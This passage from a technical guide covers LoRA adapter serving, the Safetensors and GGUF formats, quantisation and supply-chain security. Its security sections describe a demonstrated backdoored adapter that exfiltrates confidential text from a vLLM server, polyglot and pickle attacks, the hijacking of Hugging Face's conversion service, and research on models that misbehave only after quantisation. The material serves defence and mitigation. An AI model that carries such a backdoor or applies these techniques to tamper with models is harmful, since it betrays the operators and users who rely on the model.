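To merge an adapter, a program computes W′ once for each matrix and saves the result as an ordinary model. The merged model does no extra work per token, and an engine needs no LoRA support to run it, but it is as large as the base model. Hugging Face notes that users can no longer disable or remove the adapter after merging, and that some quantisation methods do not allow merging. Someone who receives only the merged file can't examine the adapter separately from the base model.

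The other method leaves W unchanged and computes the adapter's contribution for each request. For an input x, the engine calculates Wx and (α/r)BAx and adds the two. It doesn't need to build the full matrix BA, because it can multiply x by A to get r numbers and then multiply those by B to get a full-length vector. In the example above, this adds 131,072 multiplications per token to the 16.8 million for Wx.

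An adapter delays responses by much more than the extra arithmetic suggests. Tran and Yu measured the delay in vLLM on a recent NVIDIA graphics processor, Blackwell, with Qwen3-8B answering one request at a time. An adapter of rank 64 adds about 3% to the multiplications for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but it added 16% to the response time with a 16-bit base model, 26% with an 8-bit one and 43% with a 4-bit one. The adapter's calculations run as several small programs that wait for one another, and each takes about the same time however fast the base model becomes. EpiLoRA, their plugin for vLLM, runs part of this work at the same time as the base model's multiplication. On the older Hopper processors, it reduced the time per token by up to 24% compared with vLLM's fastest configuration.

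Merging at full precision is therefore the faster choice for a single fine-tuned model in constant use, but not when an operator has several. Hu and colleagues proposed switching between tasks by subtracting one adapter from the weights and adding another. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested this design and found that it performed better than keeping adapters separate when there was only one, but worse when there were more than two, because the processor was often idle during the switches.

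### Batching requests for different adapters

At each step, an engine produces one token per request, and the graphics processor has to read the model's weights from its memory. This reading takes up most of the time, so handling many requests in the same step takes little longer than handling one. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that going from 1 request to 32 lengthened a step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts. But requests can share a step this way only if they use the same weights, and each merged model has its own.

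Punica recovers the saving by splitting the calculation. Suppose five requests arrive, three for an adapter that writes database queries and two for one that answers medical questions. The engine groups the requests by adapter, then multiplies all five inputs by W in one operation. A GPU program called SGMV then multiplies the first three inputs by the database adapter's A and the last two by the medical adapter's A in a single run. A second run multiplies those results by each adapter's B, and the engine adds the output to the result from W.

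Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor, whether the requests all used the same adapter or each used a different one. Chen and colleagues report up to 12 times the throughput of other systems, with 2 milliseconds of added delay per token. With a 70-billion-weight model on eight processors, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second, and vLLM produced 21 to 25 when the requests were for several fine-tuned models. vLLM did not support LoRA then, so they ran it without adapters and ignored the time it would have needed to switch models. Both choices favoured vLLM, but it was still slower because it could batch only requests for the same model.

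S-LoRA, published a month later, addressed memory management. A processor has to hold the base model, the adapters in use and the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that the engine stores for the text so far. Adapters and caches vary in size, and loading and removing them leaves gaps too small to use. S-LoRA divides the memory into equal pages. An adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16 pages and a cache tensor for 500 tokens takes 500, so either can use pages freed by the other. The remaining adapters are kept in the computer's main memory, and the engine uses the queue of requests to predict which adapters to fetch next.

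Sheng and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on one A100, using a 7-billion-weight Llama and adapters of rank 8. The table gives requests completed per second.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM with merged copies | Server built on PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not run |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not run |

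S-LoRA lost only about 5% of its speed when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The processor never needs more different adapters at once than there are requests in the batch, however many are waiting in ordinary memory.

### Serving engines in 2026

vLLM now has its own multi-adapter support, with code that Kliukovkin traces back to Punica. The operator starts the server with a base model and a list of adapters. Each adapter then appears under its own name in the list of available models, and users select one as if it were a separate model. vLLM reserves memory according to the highest rank that the operator allows, so a setting far above the adapters' real ranks wastes space. SGLang also batches different adapters together, with techniques from both Punica and S-LoRA.

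llama.cpp lets each request set a scale for every loaded adapter, and any adapter missing from the request's list gets a scale of zero. According to *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, the code change that added this feature, the server does not batch requests with different adapter settings together. One person switching between adapters will hardly notice, but many simultaneous users would lose most of what Punica gained. Ollama fixes the choice earlier. The user writes a short recipe that names a base model and an adapter, and Ollama creates a new model from it. A request then selects that model and cannot attach a different adapter.

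The time needed to serve a batch depends heavily on how many different adapters its requests use. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran vLLM with 256 simultaneous requests on a Llama model of 3 billion weights. Each step took 21.9 milliseconds with 8 adapters and 48.8 with 128. They found that vLLM sets aside enough work units for the whole batch for every adapter, so an adapter with 10 requests gets sixteen units when it needs one. Punica's speed hardly varied with the mix of adapters, but its batches had at most 32 requests.

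LoRazor sets aside fewer units and stops applying the adapter partway through some replies, so the base model finishes them alone. Throughput rose by up to 3.02 times, while accuracy fell by 2.89% in relative terms. That gain was with 128 adapters, and Kliukovkin notes that these were built from only four trained ones. With four adapters, the gain was between 4% and 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models needed separate work because the engine has to sort tokens by expert as well as by adapter. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Maddix Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's engineers added LoRA support for these models to vLLM. In their first version, users waited ten times as long for the first token as with the base model, because the server recompiled part of its code for every new prompt length. By version 0.15.0, OpenAI's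 GPT-OSS 20B with eight adapters generated 144 tokens per second, and the first token arrived after 135 milliseconds. Settings that Amazon supplies to its cloud customers improved these figures to 171 tokens per second and 124 milliseconds.

Adapters also run on consumer hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports up to 1,683 tokens per second from a 4-bit Qwen3-8B with three adapters on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, and describes the overhead of switching adapters as minimal. The 43% that Tran and Yu measured on a 4-bit base model is a better measure of an adapter's overhead for one user, because they compared the same engine with and without LoRA on a single request. The consumer test ran many requests at once and compared its adapter workload with a different workload that used no adapters.

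Reported speed-ups in this field are also hard to interpret. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems for serving many adapters and found that 27 of the papers used "vLLM" as a baseline, but meant at least five different configurations by it. Some used vLLM's built-in adapter support, while others, including S-LoRA, used merged copies. S-LoRA's fourfold advantage is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with vLLM today. The median system was also tested mainly with 20 adapters, although many abstracts mention thousands. Real demand may be concentrated on even fewer adapters. In one deployment with more than a thousand adapters for a single model, five received over 70% of the requests.

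### Risks in loading an adapter

Loading an adapter can also load a much larger base model that the adapter's publisher chose. When Transformers finds an `adapter_config.json` in a repository, it reads the base model's name from the file and loads that model too, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. The base model's repository may have a different owner and may contain pickle weights or an altered chat template, which a scan of the adapter's files would miss. If the revision field is empty, Transformers fetches the current version, which can change after someone has checked it. Users can avoid this by loading a base model of their choice at a fixed revision and then attaching the adapter. With vLLM, the operator names the base model when starting the server.

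Old adapters in the `.bin` format are as dangerous to load as any other pickle checkpoint, despite their small size. Hugging Face warns of this on its page about adapter files, and PEFT now saves Safetensors by default. Both formats hold the same table of tensors, so an owner can convert an old adapter to Safetensors without retraining it. PyTorch's restricted loader should accept a file that contains only this table, so a rejection is grounds for suspicion.

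The security risk most specific to adapters comes from servers that accept new ones while running. vLLM has *endpoints* (web addresses) for loading and unloading adapters, which work only if the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. An older vLLM page, *Using LoRA adapters*, called this "risky" in production because users might take part in managing the adapters. The current documentation is stricter and tells operators not to use it in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment".

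Red Hat (2026), a software company, showed what could happen if an operator ignores that warning. Its engineer loaded a backdoored adapter into a running vLLM server, used it in a simulated test to send confidential text to an outside address, and then unloaded it. The server never restarted, and Red Hat says the server's log showed only ordinary successful requests. The company also says the setting ends up in production because people copy configurations from development machines.

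Even with the setting enabled, an attacker needs to reach the endpoint and have an adapter somewhere the server can load it from. A newly loaded adapter affects only requests that select it by name. But vLLM also has an option, intended for reinforcement learning, where the weights change constantly, to replace an adapter while keeping its name. An attacker who misused this option could change the model for everyone already using that name.

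vLLM can also load adapters through plugins, which act when a request names a model that the server doesn't have. One plugin looks in a local folder and another downloads from Hugging Face. The second accepts only repositories on the operator's list, but vLLM still describes remote downloading as insecure and unsuitable for production.

Red Hat advises operators to leave run-time loading off and name the approved adapters when the server starts. Operators should store these adapters privately and identify each by a cryptographic digest, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed. They should also require a key for the server's interface and let only known programs reach it over the network. Red Hat sells products that enforce these rules, but vLLM itself supports the start-up list and the key.

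Some tools can't follow the first part of that advice. According to AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, AIBrix, an open-source system for managing vLLM on clusters of machines, requires the run-time setting for its adapter feature. TheBrix document also describes this setup as ready for production. The setup can meet vLLM's condition if the network lets only AIBrix reach the loading endpoint. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates engines across many machines, also loads adapters at run time, from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. Researchers have paid little attention to whether to admit untrusted adapters, and none of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin studied deals with the question.

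## Safetensors, a format that holds only numbers

PyTorch's restricted loader and the scanners on Hugging Face are meant to make pickle safer. In 2022 Hugging Face instead designed Safetensors, a format that cannot express a function call. A Safetensors file contains a JSON table of contents followed by raw numbers.

Hugging Face explained its reasons for creating the format in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a joint statement with that research group and the image-model company Stability AI. Anyone could upload a model to the hub, and few people in machine learning knew that pickle files could run code. Hugging Face could only flag suspicious PyTorch files already on the hub. No existing format met all of its requirements. Besides safety, the developers wanted programs to load part of a tensor without reading the rest, and they wanted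 the same file to work in both PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### The layout, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the library's documentation, specifies the format. The first 8 bytes store the header's length, N, as a whole number with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the JSON header, which lists each tensor's name with three fields: `dtype` (the number type), `shape`, and `data_offsets` (where the tensor's data begins and ends). The rest of the file is tensor data.

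Here is a complete 88-byte file. It holds one tensor called `weight`, a 2 by 2 table of 32-bit numbers with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second.

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | N = 64 (written here in hexadecimal) |
| 8–69 | `{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The header, 62 characters |
| 70–71 | Two spaces | Padding that brings the header to 64 bytes |
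| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

The tensor has 2 × 2 = 4 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it takes up 16 bytes. Its offsets are 0 and 16, where 16 is the position just after its last byte. A second tensor with three 16-bit numbers would take up 6 bytes and have offsets 16 and 22.

Offsets count from the start of the data, not the file. To find a tensor in the file, a program adds 8 + N to the tensor's first offset, which here gives 8 + 64 + 0 = 72. If offsets counted from the start of the file, they would depend on the length of the header that contains them.

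The same arithmetic works for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In its file, one tensor of 768 32-bit numbers has the offsets 223154176 and 223157248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, or 768 × 4.

The header can also have an entry called `__metadata__`, which holds pairs of text strings. In GPT-2's file, this entry contains only a note that the tensors are in PyTorch's format.

### What the rules prevent

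The header's length is stored in eight bytes, which can express a number up to about 18 billion billion. A program that tried to read a header that long could run out of memory, so the library rejects any header over 100 MB. PyTorch Foundation's *Safetensors* describes this limit as protection against denial of service, an attack that aims only to make a program stop working. Ordinary models stay far below the limit, because each tensor's entry takes roughly a hundred bytes and 100 MB has room for about a million of them.

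Each tensor's data must begin where the previous tensor's data ends. If tensors could overlap, a header could list a thousand tensors that all pointed to the same gigabyte, and a program that copied each one would need a terabyte of memory. Gaps would let someone hide other content between tensors. The last tensor must also end at the end of the file, which stops anyone from adding a second file after the data and lets the library reject incomplete downloads.

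The library also checks that each tensor's shape and number type match the amount of data between its offsets. PyTorch's restricted pickle reader lacked a comparable check until version 2.10.0.

The ban on overlaps complicates storing the many language models that use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict the next one. A PyTorch checkpoint can list that table under two names that refer to the same stored data. Hugging Face's conversion script keeps one name, deletes the other and records the link in `__metadata__`. The program that loads the model then has to reconnect the two parts of the model that use the table.

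### What the format guarantees

Reading the tensors in a Safetensors file runs no code from that file. The reader parses the JSON, checks the sizes, and copies or maps the data. No value in the file can make the reader call a function.

This guarantee covers only the weight file, not the whole repository. A loading program may still run a publisher's code because of an entry in `config.json`, or because the program acts on text in the metadata. Well-formed numbers can also make the model misbehave. The file can contain unusable values too, because the library accepts infinity and "not a number", which is the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero.

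Safetensors has no checksum or digital signature. Anyone who can replace a file can write new numbers and a matching header, and the new file will be as valid as the original.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the software reading the file has no serious bugs. Hugging Face wrote its library in Rust, a language that checks most memory accesses, so a mistake with an offset normally stops the program instead of corrupting its memory. Developers who write their own reader in C or C++ have to add those checks themselves.

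### Loading only part of a model

The header gives every tensor's position, so a program can read one tensor and skip the others, even over a network. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a short program that requests the first 8 bytes of a file on the hub and then the header. This retrieves the name, type and shape of every tensor without downloading any weights.

Programs usually memory-map a Safetensors file stored on a local disk. The data is already in the form the processor uses, so a tensor can use the mapped bytes without copying them. According to the joint statement, Safetensors files load around 100 times faster than PyTorch files on a CPU. Mapping a file takes almost no time whatever its size, so part of that gain probably comes from postponing the read.

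Partial loading helps most when a model is too large for one graphics processor. In *tensor parallelism*, each processor holds a slice of every large matrix. A 3,584 by 3,584 matrix in Qwen2-7B, for example, occupies 25.7 MB at 16 bits per number. If four processors divide it by rows, each process can read its 896 rows as one continuous 6.4 MB block. If they divide it by columns, each process must read its share in many small pieces, 1,792 bytes from each of the 3,584 rows, which is slower. In *pipeline parallelism*, each processor holds some of the layers, so its process reads only the tensors for those layers. Without partial loading, all four processes might have to read the model's full 15 GB.

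Publishers usually split a large model across several files, each with its own header. A separate file, `model.safetensors.index.json`, contains a table called `weight_map` that gives the file name for each tensor. A process looks up the tensors it needs and opens only the files that contain them.

Loading can still be slower than the disk allows. In *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, Chiba, Sethi and colleagues (2025) found that programs often create each tensor in the computer's main memory and then copy it to the graphics processor, which leaves much of the disk's speed unused. Their library, from IBM, first copies groups of tensors to the processor. vLLM offers the library as a loading option, according to its *Loading model weights with fastsafetensors*.

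Memory mapping doesn't suit every machine. The release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026) list an alternative that reads the file with ordinary system calls, and a faster way to load data into the graphics memory of Apple's chips.

### The 2023 audit

Before making Safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted outside experts to test its safety. EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits, which also makes the Fickling scanner. Two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023.

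In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023), Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues report ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the tenth. They judged the library's memory safety strong, but its arithmetic, handling of input data and documentation weak.

One medium-severity problem was that the library did not compare the offsets with the size of the file, so someone could append a second file and create a *polyglot*, a file that is valid in two formats. Some formats, including ZIP, allow other data to come first. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a format based on ZIP, so one file could contain a harmless Safetensors model and a backdoored Keras model. The program that opened the file would determine which model the user got. The consultants made polyglots with four formats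 and packed them into their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

The second medium-severity problem was that the library multiplied a tensor's dimensions to get its size without checking whether the result was too large for the computer's number type. A result that is too large wraps around to a small number, like a car's odometer, so the header could declare an enormous tensor that seemed to match a few bytes of data. Using that tensor could crash the program. The third problem was that the library's tests rarely included hostile files, which helps explain why the other two had gone unnoticed.

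The consultants also found that different programs could read the same header differently. Hugging Face's library rejects a header that lists the same name twice, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different tensors from the same file.

On 26 April, Trail of Bits reviewed the changes and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The library now rejects extra data at the end of a file and checks its multiplications. Hugging Face resolved the problems with duplicate names and "not a number" values by improving the documentation. The tenth problem concerned tensors with no numbers in them, which Hugging Face banned and then allowed again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

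Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended starting the file with a signature (fixed bytes that identify the format), adding a version number and, in the longer term, replacing JSON. Hugging Face has kept the original layout, which starts with the header length, followed by JSON.

The audit covered one version of Hugging Face's own library, but not readers written by others or the services running on the hub. The problem with undetermined severity was in a script that came with the library for converting PyTorch checkpoints. The script loaded them with `weights_only` off, so a malicious checkpoint could run code during conversion. The consultants didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the hub. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and Trail of Bits marked the problem as resolved.

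The joint statement reported that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. Its list of important findings left out the conversion script.

### How the conversion service could be hijacked

Hugging Face ran the conversion script on its hub as a public service. A user could enter the name of any public repository, including someone else's. The service downloaded the PyTorch checkpoint, converted it to Safetensors and opened a *pull request*, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. These requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

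In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a checkpoint to take over Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the service still loaded checkpoints without restrictions, and that the warning added after the audit appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line. HiddenLayer submitted a checkpoint containing code to the live service, which ran the code and contacted an outside address HiddenLayer controlled.

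The service kept SFconvertbot's access token in the same container where it loaded the checkpoints. An attacker could have stolen the token and sent altered weights from this trusted account to any repository on the site. Many owners would probably have accepted them, because they expected the account to offer safer copies of their models.

HiddenLayer also described how an attacker could change the running service so that it tampered with every model it converted afterwards. The researchers tested this on an imitation they built on the hub, not on the real service, and say they did not take the token.

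SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model, but could not rule out that someone had used the flaw earlier.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing. As of March 2026, the service's code loads checkpoints with `weights_only` on, which blocks the attack HiddenLayer described. It also compares every tensor it saves with the one it loaded, which catches faulty conversions but would not stop an attacker who already controlled the program. The service now depends on PyTorch's restricted loader, which has had serious flaws, so Hugging Face has to keep the service's copy of PyTorch up to date.

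### How far developers have switched

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 repositories that were older than Safetensors and still active in 2024. It found 418 changes that added Safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from owners accepting a pull request from the conversion service rather than converting the model themselves.

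Of the repositories that switched, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files, so programs that don't prioritize Safetensors may still load the pickle version. The two versions can also differ if the owner updates only one.

The service had proposed conversions for 35,094 repositories across the whole hub. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the pull requests and left 83.5% open. When Hugging Face's own staff made the request, the figure was 93%. The overall acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

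Casey and colleagues suggest that many developers distrust the format or the tool, but many owners may have left the pull request open because they had no reason to act. Each request includes the line "feel free to ignore this PR" and a note that the demonstration on the model's page will use the converted file anyway.

The developers who discussed the requests mostly wanted proof that the new file worked. Some reported files that would not load or performed worse, and one found that the converted model behaved like the base model instead of the fine-tuned one. Casey and colleagues had only 27 discussions with at least two comments from people, so they can't say how common such failures were. They suggest that the format itself may affect a model's accuracy, but a faulty conversion seems more likely because Safetensors stores the same numbers as the original checkpoint. The shared tensors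 are one plausible cause, since the loading program has to reconnect them. Another developer cared little about security and valued Safetensors for loading faster.

The 1,032 repositories all existed before Safetensors appeared, so they don't show which format people use for new models. People usually save those in the software's default format. After the audit, Hugging Face began installing Safetensors with Transformers and planned to make it the default format for saving models. Safetensors is now the default for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

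With that announcement, on 8 April 2026, the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. The foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation, now holds the trademark and the code repository. Two Hugging Face developers still lead the daily work, and existing files load as before. The maintainers plan to add built-in support for loading only the weights each processor needs, and to standardise how the format stores more kinds of quantised numbers.

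They are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can save models as Safetensors. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) still listed Safetensors as a separate project on 4 December. If PyTorch adopts the format, people who save a plain state dict could stop using pickle. Saving a whole model object would still require pickle, because Safetensors cannot store Python objects.

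## GGUF, one file for running a quantised model on one's own machine

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 for people without a server. The main goal, according to its original README, was to run a model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). A C program on a laptop needs weights that take up little memory, along with settings and a tokenizer that it can read without Python. GGUF stores all of these in one file.

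### From GGML to GGUF

llama.cpp does its arithmetic with ggml, a tensor library that Gerganov also wrote, and its first file format took the library's name. The GGUF specification, which ggml publishes, describes three earlier formats. GGML had no version number, and GGMF added one. GGJT also aligned the tensors in the file so that programs could memory-map them.

All three stored the model's settings as a list of unnamed numbers in a fixed order. Developers could add a new setting only at the end of the list, and doing so broke existing files. The files also didn't identify the model's architecture, so a program couldn't show the user a sensible error when the architecture was unfamiliar.

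Changes to quantisation caused more trouble. In the discussion where ggml contributors planned the new format, a developer recalled two incompatible changes within two weeks. People who shared converted models had to redo their files each time. TheBloke (2023), a volunteer who converted many models, uploaded replacements on 20 May, one day after the change, under the title *New GGMLv3 format for breaking llama.cpp change*.

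GGUF gives every setting a name and a type. A program can look up the names it needs and skip the rest, so developers can add a setting without breaking older files. Gerganov merged the new format into llama.cpp on 21 August 2023. In the pull request, he warned that this would be another breaking change and told users to download the original weights and convert them again. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user reported that llama.cpp had rejected an older file with the error "invalid magic number 67676a74", which is the hexadecimal code for `ggjt`.

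The contributors had considered using Safetensors. Several liked its simple layout, but it couldn't describe ggml's quantised numbers, and reading its header would have required a JSON parser in a project that avoided outside code. They also wanted to keep changing their quantisation methods without needing another project's permission. The developer who proposed GGUF hoped that everyone would move to Safetensors within a few months. More than three years later, llama.cpp still uses GGUF, although ggml.ai, the company behind ggml and llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

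### The layout

A GGUF file starts with a short header, followed by the metadata, a table of tensors, padding and the tensor data. The example below stores the same 2 by 2 table of numbers as the 88-byte Safetensors file described earlier. It has one metadata entry and takes 144 bytes. It contains every part of the format, but llama.cpp couldn't run it because a real Llama model needs more settings.

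| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `GGUF` | The *magic number*, fixed bytes that identify the format |
| 4–7 | 3 | Version of the format |
| 8–15 | 1 | Number of tensors |
| 16–23 | 1 | Number of metadata entries |
| 24–51 | 20, `general.architecture` | Length of the entry's name, then the name |
| 52–55 | 8 | Type of the value (8 means text) |
| 56–68 | 5, `llama` | Length of the text, then the text |
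| 69–82 | 6, `weight` | Length of the tensor's name, then the name |
| 83–102 | 2, 2, 2 | Number of dimensions, then the size of each |
| 103–106 | 0 | Number type (0 means 32-bit) |
| 107–114 | 0 | Where the tensor starts within the data |
| 115–127 | Zeros | Padding |
| 128–143 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | The tensor data |

The padding makes the data start at a multiple of 32 bytes, the default alignment, and each later tensor must also start at such a multiple. Processors read aligned data more efficiently, and a program can use the numbers directly from a memory-mapped file. A file can set a different alignment in its metadata, but the value must be a multiple of 8.

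Metadata values can be of thirteen types, including whole numbers of several sizes, true/false values, text, and arrays, which can contain other arrays. Each piece of text and each array starts with its length. Whoever makes the file chooses the lengths, so a parser has to check each one before using it. Version 2 of the format widened most of these lengths from 32 to 64 bits, and version 3 added support for computers that store the most significant byte first.

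### The metadata an engine needs

In a Safetensors repository, an engine collects its settings from several small files. With GGUF, it finds them under standard names in the metadata. For a Llama model, these are the main ones:

| Name | What the engine does with it |
|---|---|
| `general.architecture` | Picks the built-in code for the model family |
| `llama.block_count`, `llama.embedding_length`, `llama.attention.head_count` | Lays out the network |
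| `llama.context_length` | Finds out how many tokens of text the model can handle |
| `general.quantization_version` | Interprets the quantised weights |
| `tokenizer.ggml.model`, `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, `tokenizer.ggml.merges` | Cuts text into tokens and turns tokens back into text |
| `tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id` | Recognises the token that ends a reply |
| `tokenizer.chat_template` | Formats every conversation |

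A GGUF file only names the model's architecture, and the engine must already contain the code for it. GGUF has no counterpart to `auto_map`, the setting that can make Transformers run a Python file from the model's repository. The chat template is currently the only program among the standard entries, though the specification mentions a possible future extension that would store the network's sequence of calculations in the file.

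In 2023, contributors disagreed about whether GGUF should include prompt formats. One said that users kept asking for them, and another objected that some models have none, such as a model trained only to continue literary prose. The prompt template became an optional entry.

According to the specification, an engine's own tokenizer may be less accurate than the original, even with the right vocabulary. A GGUF file can therefore also include a complete copy of Hugging Face's `tokenizer.json`, for engines that can use it.

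Other entries record the author, the licence, the base model and the person who quantised the file. Whoever writes the file can put anything in these fields, and the specification provides no signature to check them against. For LoRA adapters in GGUF form, the specification lists an exact match with the base model as a desired feature but doesn't say how to achieve it.

### Quantising a block of 32 weights

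GGUF can store ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, but most people use it for quantised weights. The simplest methods divide each tensor into blocks of 32 weights and give each block a single *scale*, the distance between neighbouring values that the block can represent. docs.rs' *Module quant_std*, the documentation for a library in the Rust language, gives the layout of two of them. Q4_0 stores each weight as a whole number q from 0 to 15, which fits in 4 bits. With a scale d, the engine restores the weight as

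w = d × (q − 8)

llama.cpp calculates the scale, d, by dividing the weight furthest from zero by −8. If that weight is −0.080, d is 0.01. llama.cpp then divides each weight by d, rounds the result to a whole number and adds 8. The table below shows this example for five of the 32 weights, ignoring the tiny error from storing d in 16 bits.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored as q | Restored weight | Error |
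|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.053 | 5.3 | 13 | 0.05 | −0.003 |
| 0.037 | 3.7 | 12 | 0.04 | +0.003 |
| −0.004 | −0.4 | 8 | 0 | +0.004 |
| 0.078 | 7.8 | 15 | 0.07 | −0.008 |

Most errors are no larger than half a step, or 0.005 here. The last weight's error is larger because the weight should round to 8, which would need a q of 16, and 4 bits can't hold a number above 15.

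The blocks are small because one extreme weight makes the steps coarser for the whole block. If the first weight were −0.8, the scale would be 0.1, and the engine would restore 0.053 as 0.1 and 0.037 as 0. A block size of 32 limits this loss of precision to 31 other weights.

The number of bits per weight is the size of a block divided by the number of weights in it. In Q4_0, the 32 weights take up 32 × 4 = 128 bits, and the 16-bit scale brings the total to 144 bits (18 bytes), or 4.5 bits per weight. Q8_0 uses 8 bits for each weight, so a block takes up 32 × 8 + 16 = 272 bits (34 bytes), or 8.5 bits per weight.

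A model with 8 billion weights therefore takes up 8 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 4.5 billion bytes in Q4_0, or 4.5 GB. In Q8_0 it takes up 8.5 GB, compared with 16 GB at 16 bits. Real files are slightly larger because they include metadata and keep some tensors at a higher precision.

An older llama.cpp table, copied on Hugging Face, shows how much accuracy these methods lose. It uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity was 5.2543 at 16 bits per weight, 5.2548 at 8.5 and 5.3860 at 4.5. By this measure, the 8-bit version was almost indistinguishable from the original, while the 4-bit version was 2.5% worse.

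### How the K-quants differ

Q4_0 wastes some of its sixteen values when the weights in a block aren't centred on zero. If they all lie between 0.02 and 0.08, for example, the values for negative numbers go unused. Kaitchup's *llama.cpp GGUF quantization* describes a second family of methods that also stores a minimum m for each block and restores each weight as w = d × q + m, so the sixteen values cover only the block's range. Storing a 16-bit minimum for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so Q4_1, which belongs to this family, uses 5 bits per weight.

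The *K-quants* save space by quantising the scales and minimums too. They group weights into super-blocks of 256. In Q4_K, each super-block has eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, and each sub-block has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum. Two 16-bit numbers, shared across the super-block, convert these 6-bit values back to their real size. Modular's *block_Q4_K* uses 128 bytes for the weights, 12 for the scales and minimums, and 4 for the two shared numbers. The total is 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight, so Q4_K takes up no more space than Q4_0 even though it includes minimums.

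The K-quants also search for good scales instead of calculating them from the largest weight. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first formal description of the method outside its source code. For each sub-block, the program starts with a simple scale and minimum, changes the scale slightly, rounds the weights again, and calculates the scale and minimum that best fit the rounded values. It repeats this several times to reduce the total error, in which some weights, typically the larger ones, count more.

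A name such as Q4_K_M describes a mixture. The final letter stands for small, medium or large and indicates how many layers use a more precise type than the 4 bits in the name. The measurements in llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual for its quantisation tool, show the result for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Type | Bits per weight | File size | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (not quantised) | 16.00 | 16.1 GB | 29 |
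| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 GB | 51 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.6 GB | 59 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 GB | 72 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 4.7 GB | 77 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 3.2 GB | 80 |

The engine generates text faster from a smaller file because it has less to read from memory for each token. Quantisation doesn't speed up reading the prompt, where the engine processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. In the same test, the engine read 923 prompt tokens per second with the 16-bit model and 822 with Q4_K_M.

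llama.cpp can also use an *importance matrix*, a file of measurements showing which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. The manual highly recommends one. Two people can therefore produce different Q4_K_M files from the same model if they choose different sample texts.

Egashira and colleagues describe K-quants as the most widely uploaded type and cite more than 70,000 such models on Hugging Face. According to docs.rs, however, Q4_0 and Q8_0 together make up roughly 80% of released models, though it gives no count to support that. The popularity of K-quants matters for security because Egashira and colleagues exploited their rounding to make a model that misbehaves only after someone quantises it.

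### From a fine-tuned model to a running program

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and saving the full model usually produces a folder with several Safetensors files, `config.json` and the tokenizer files. Converting this folder into a quantised GGUF file takes two steps.

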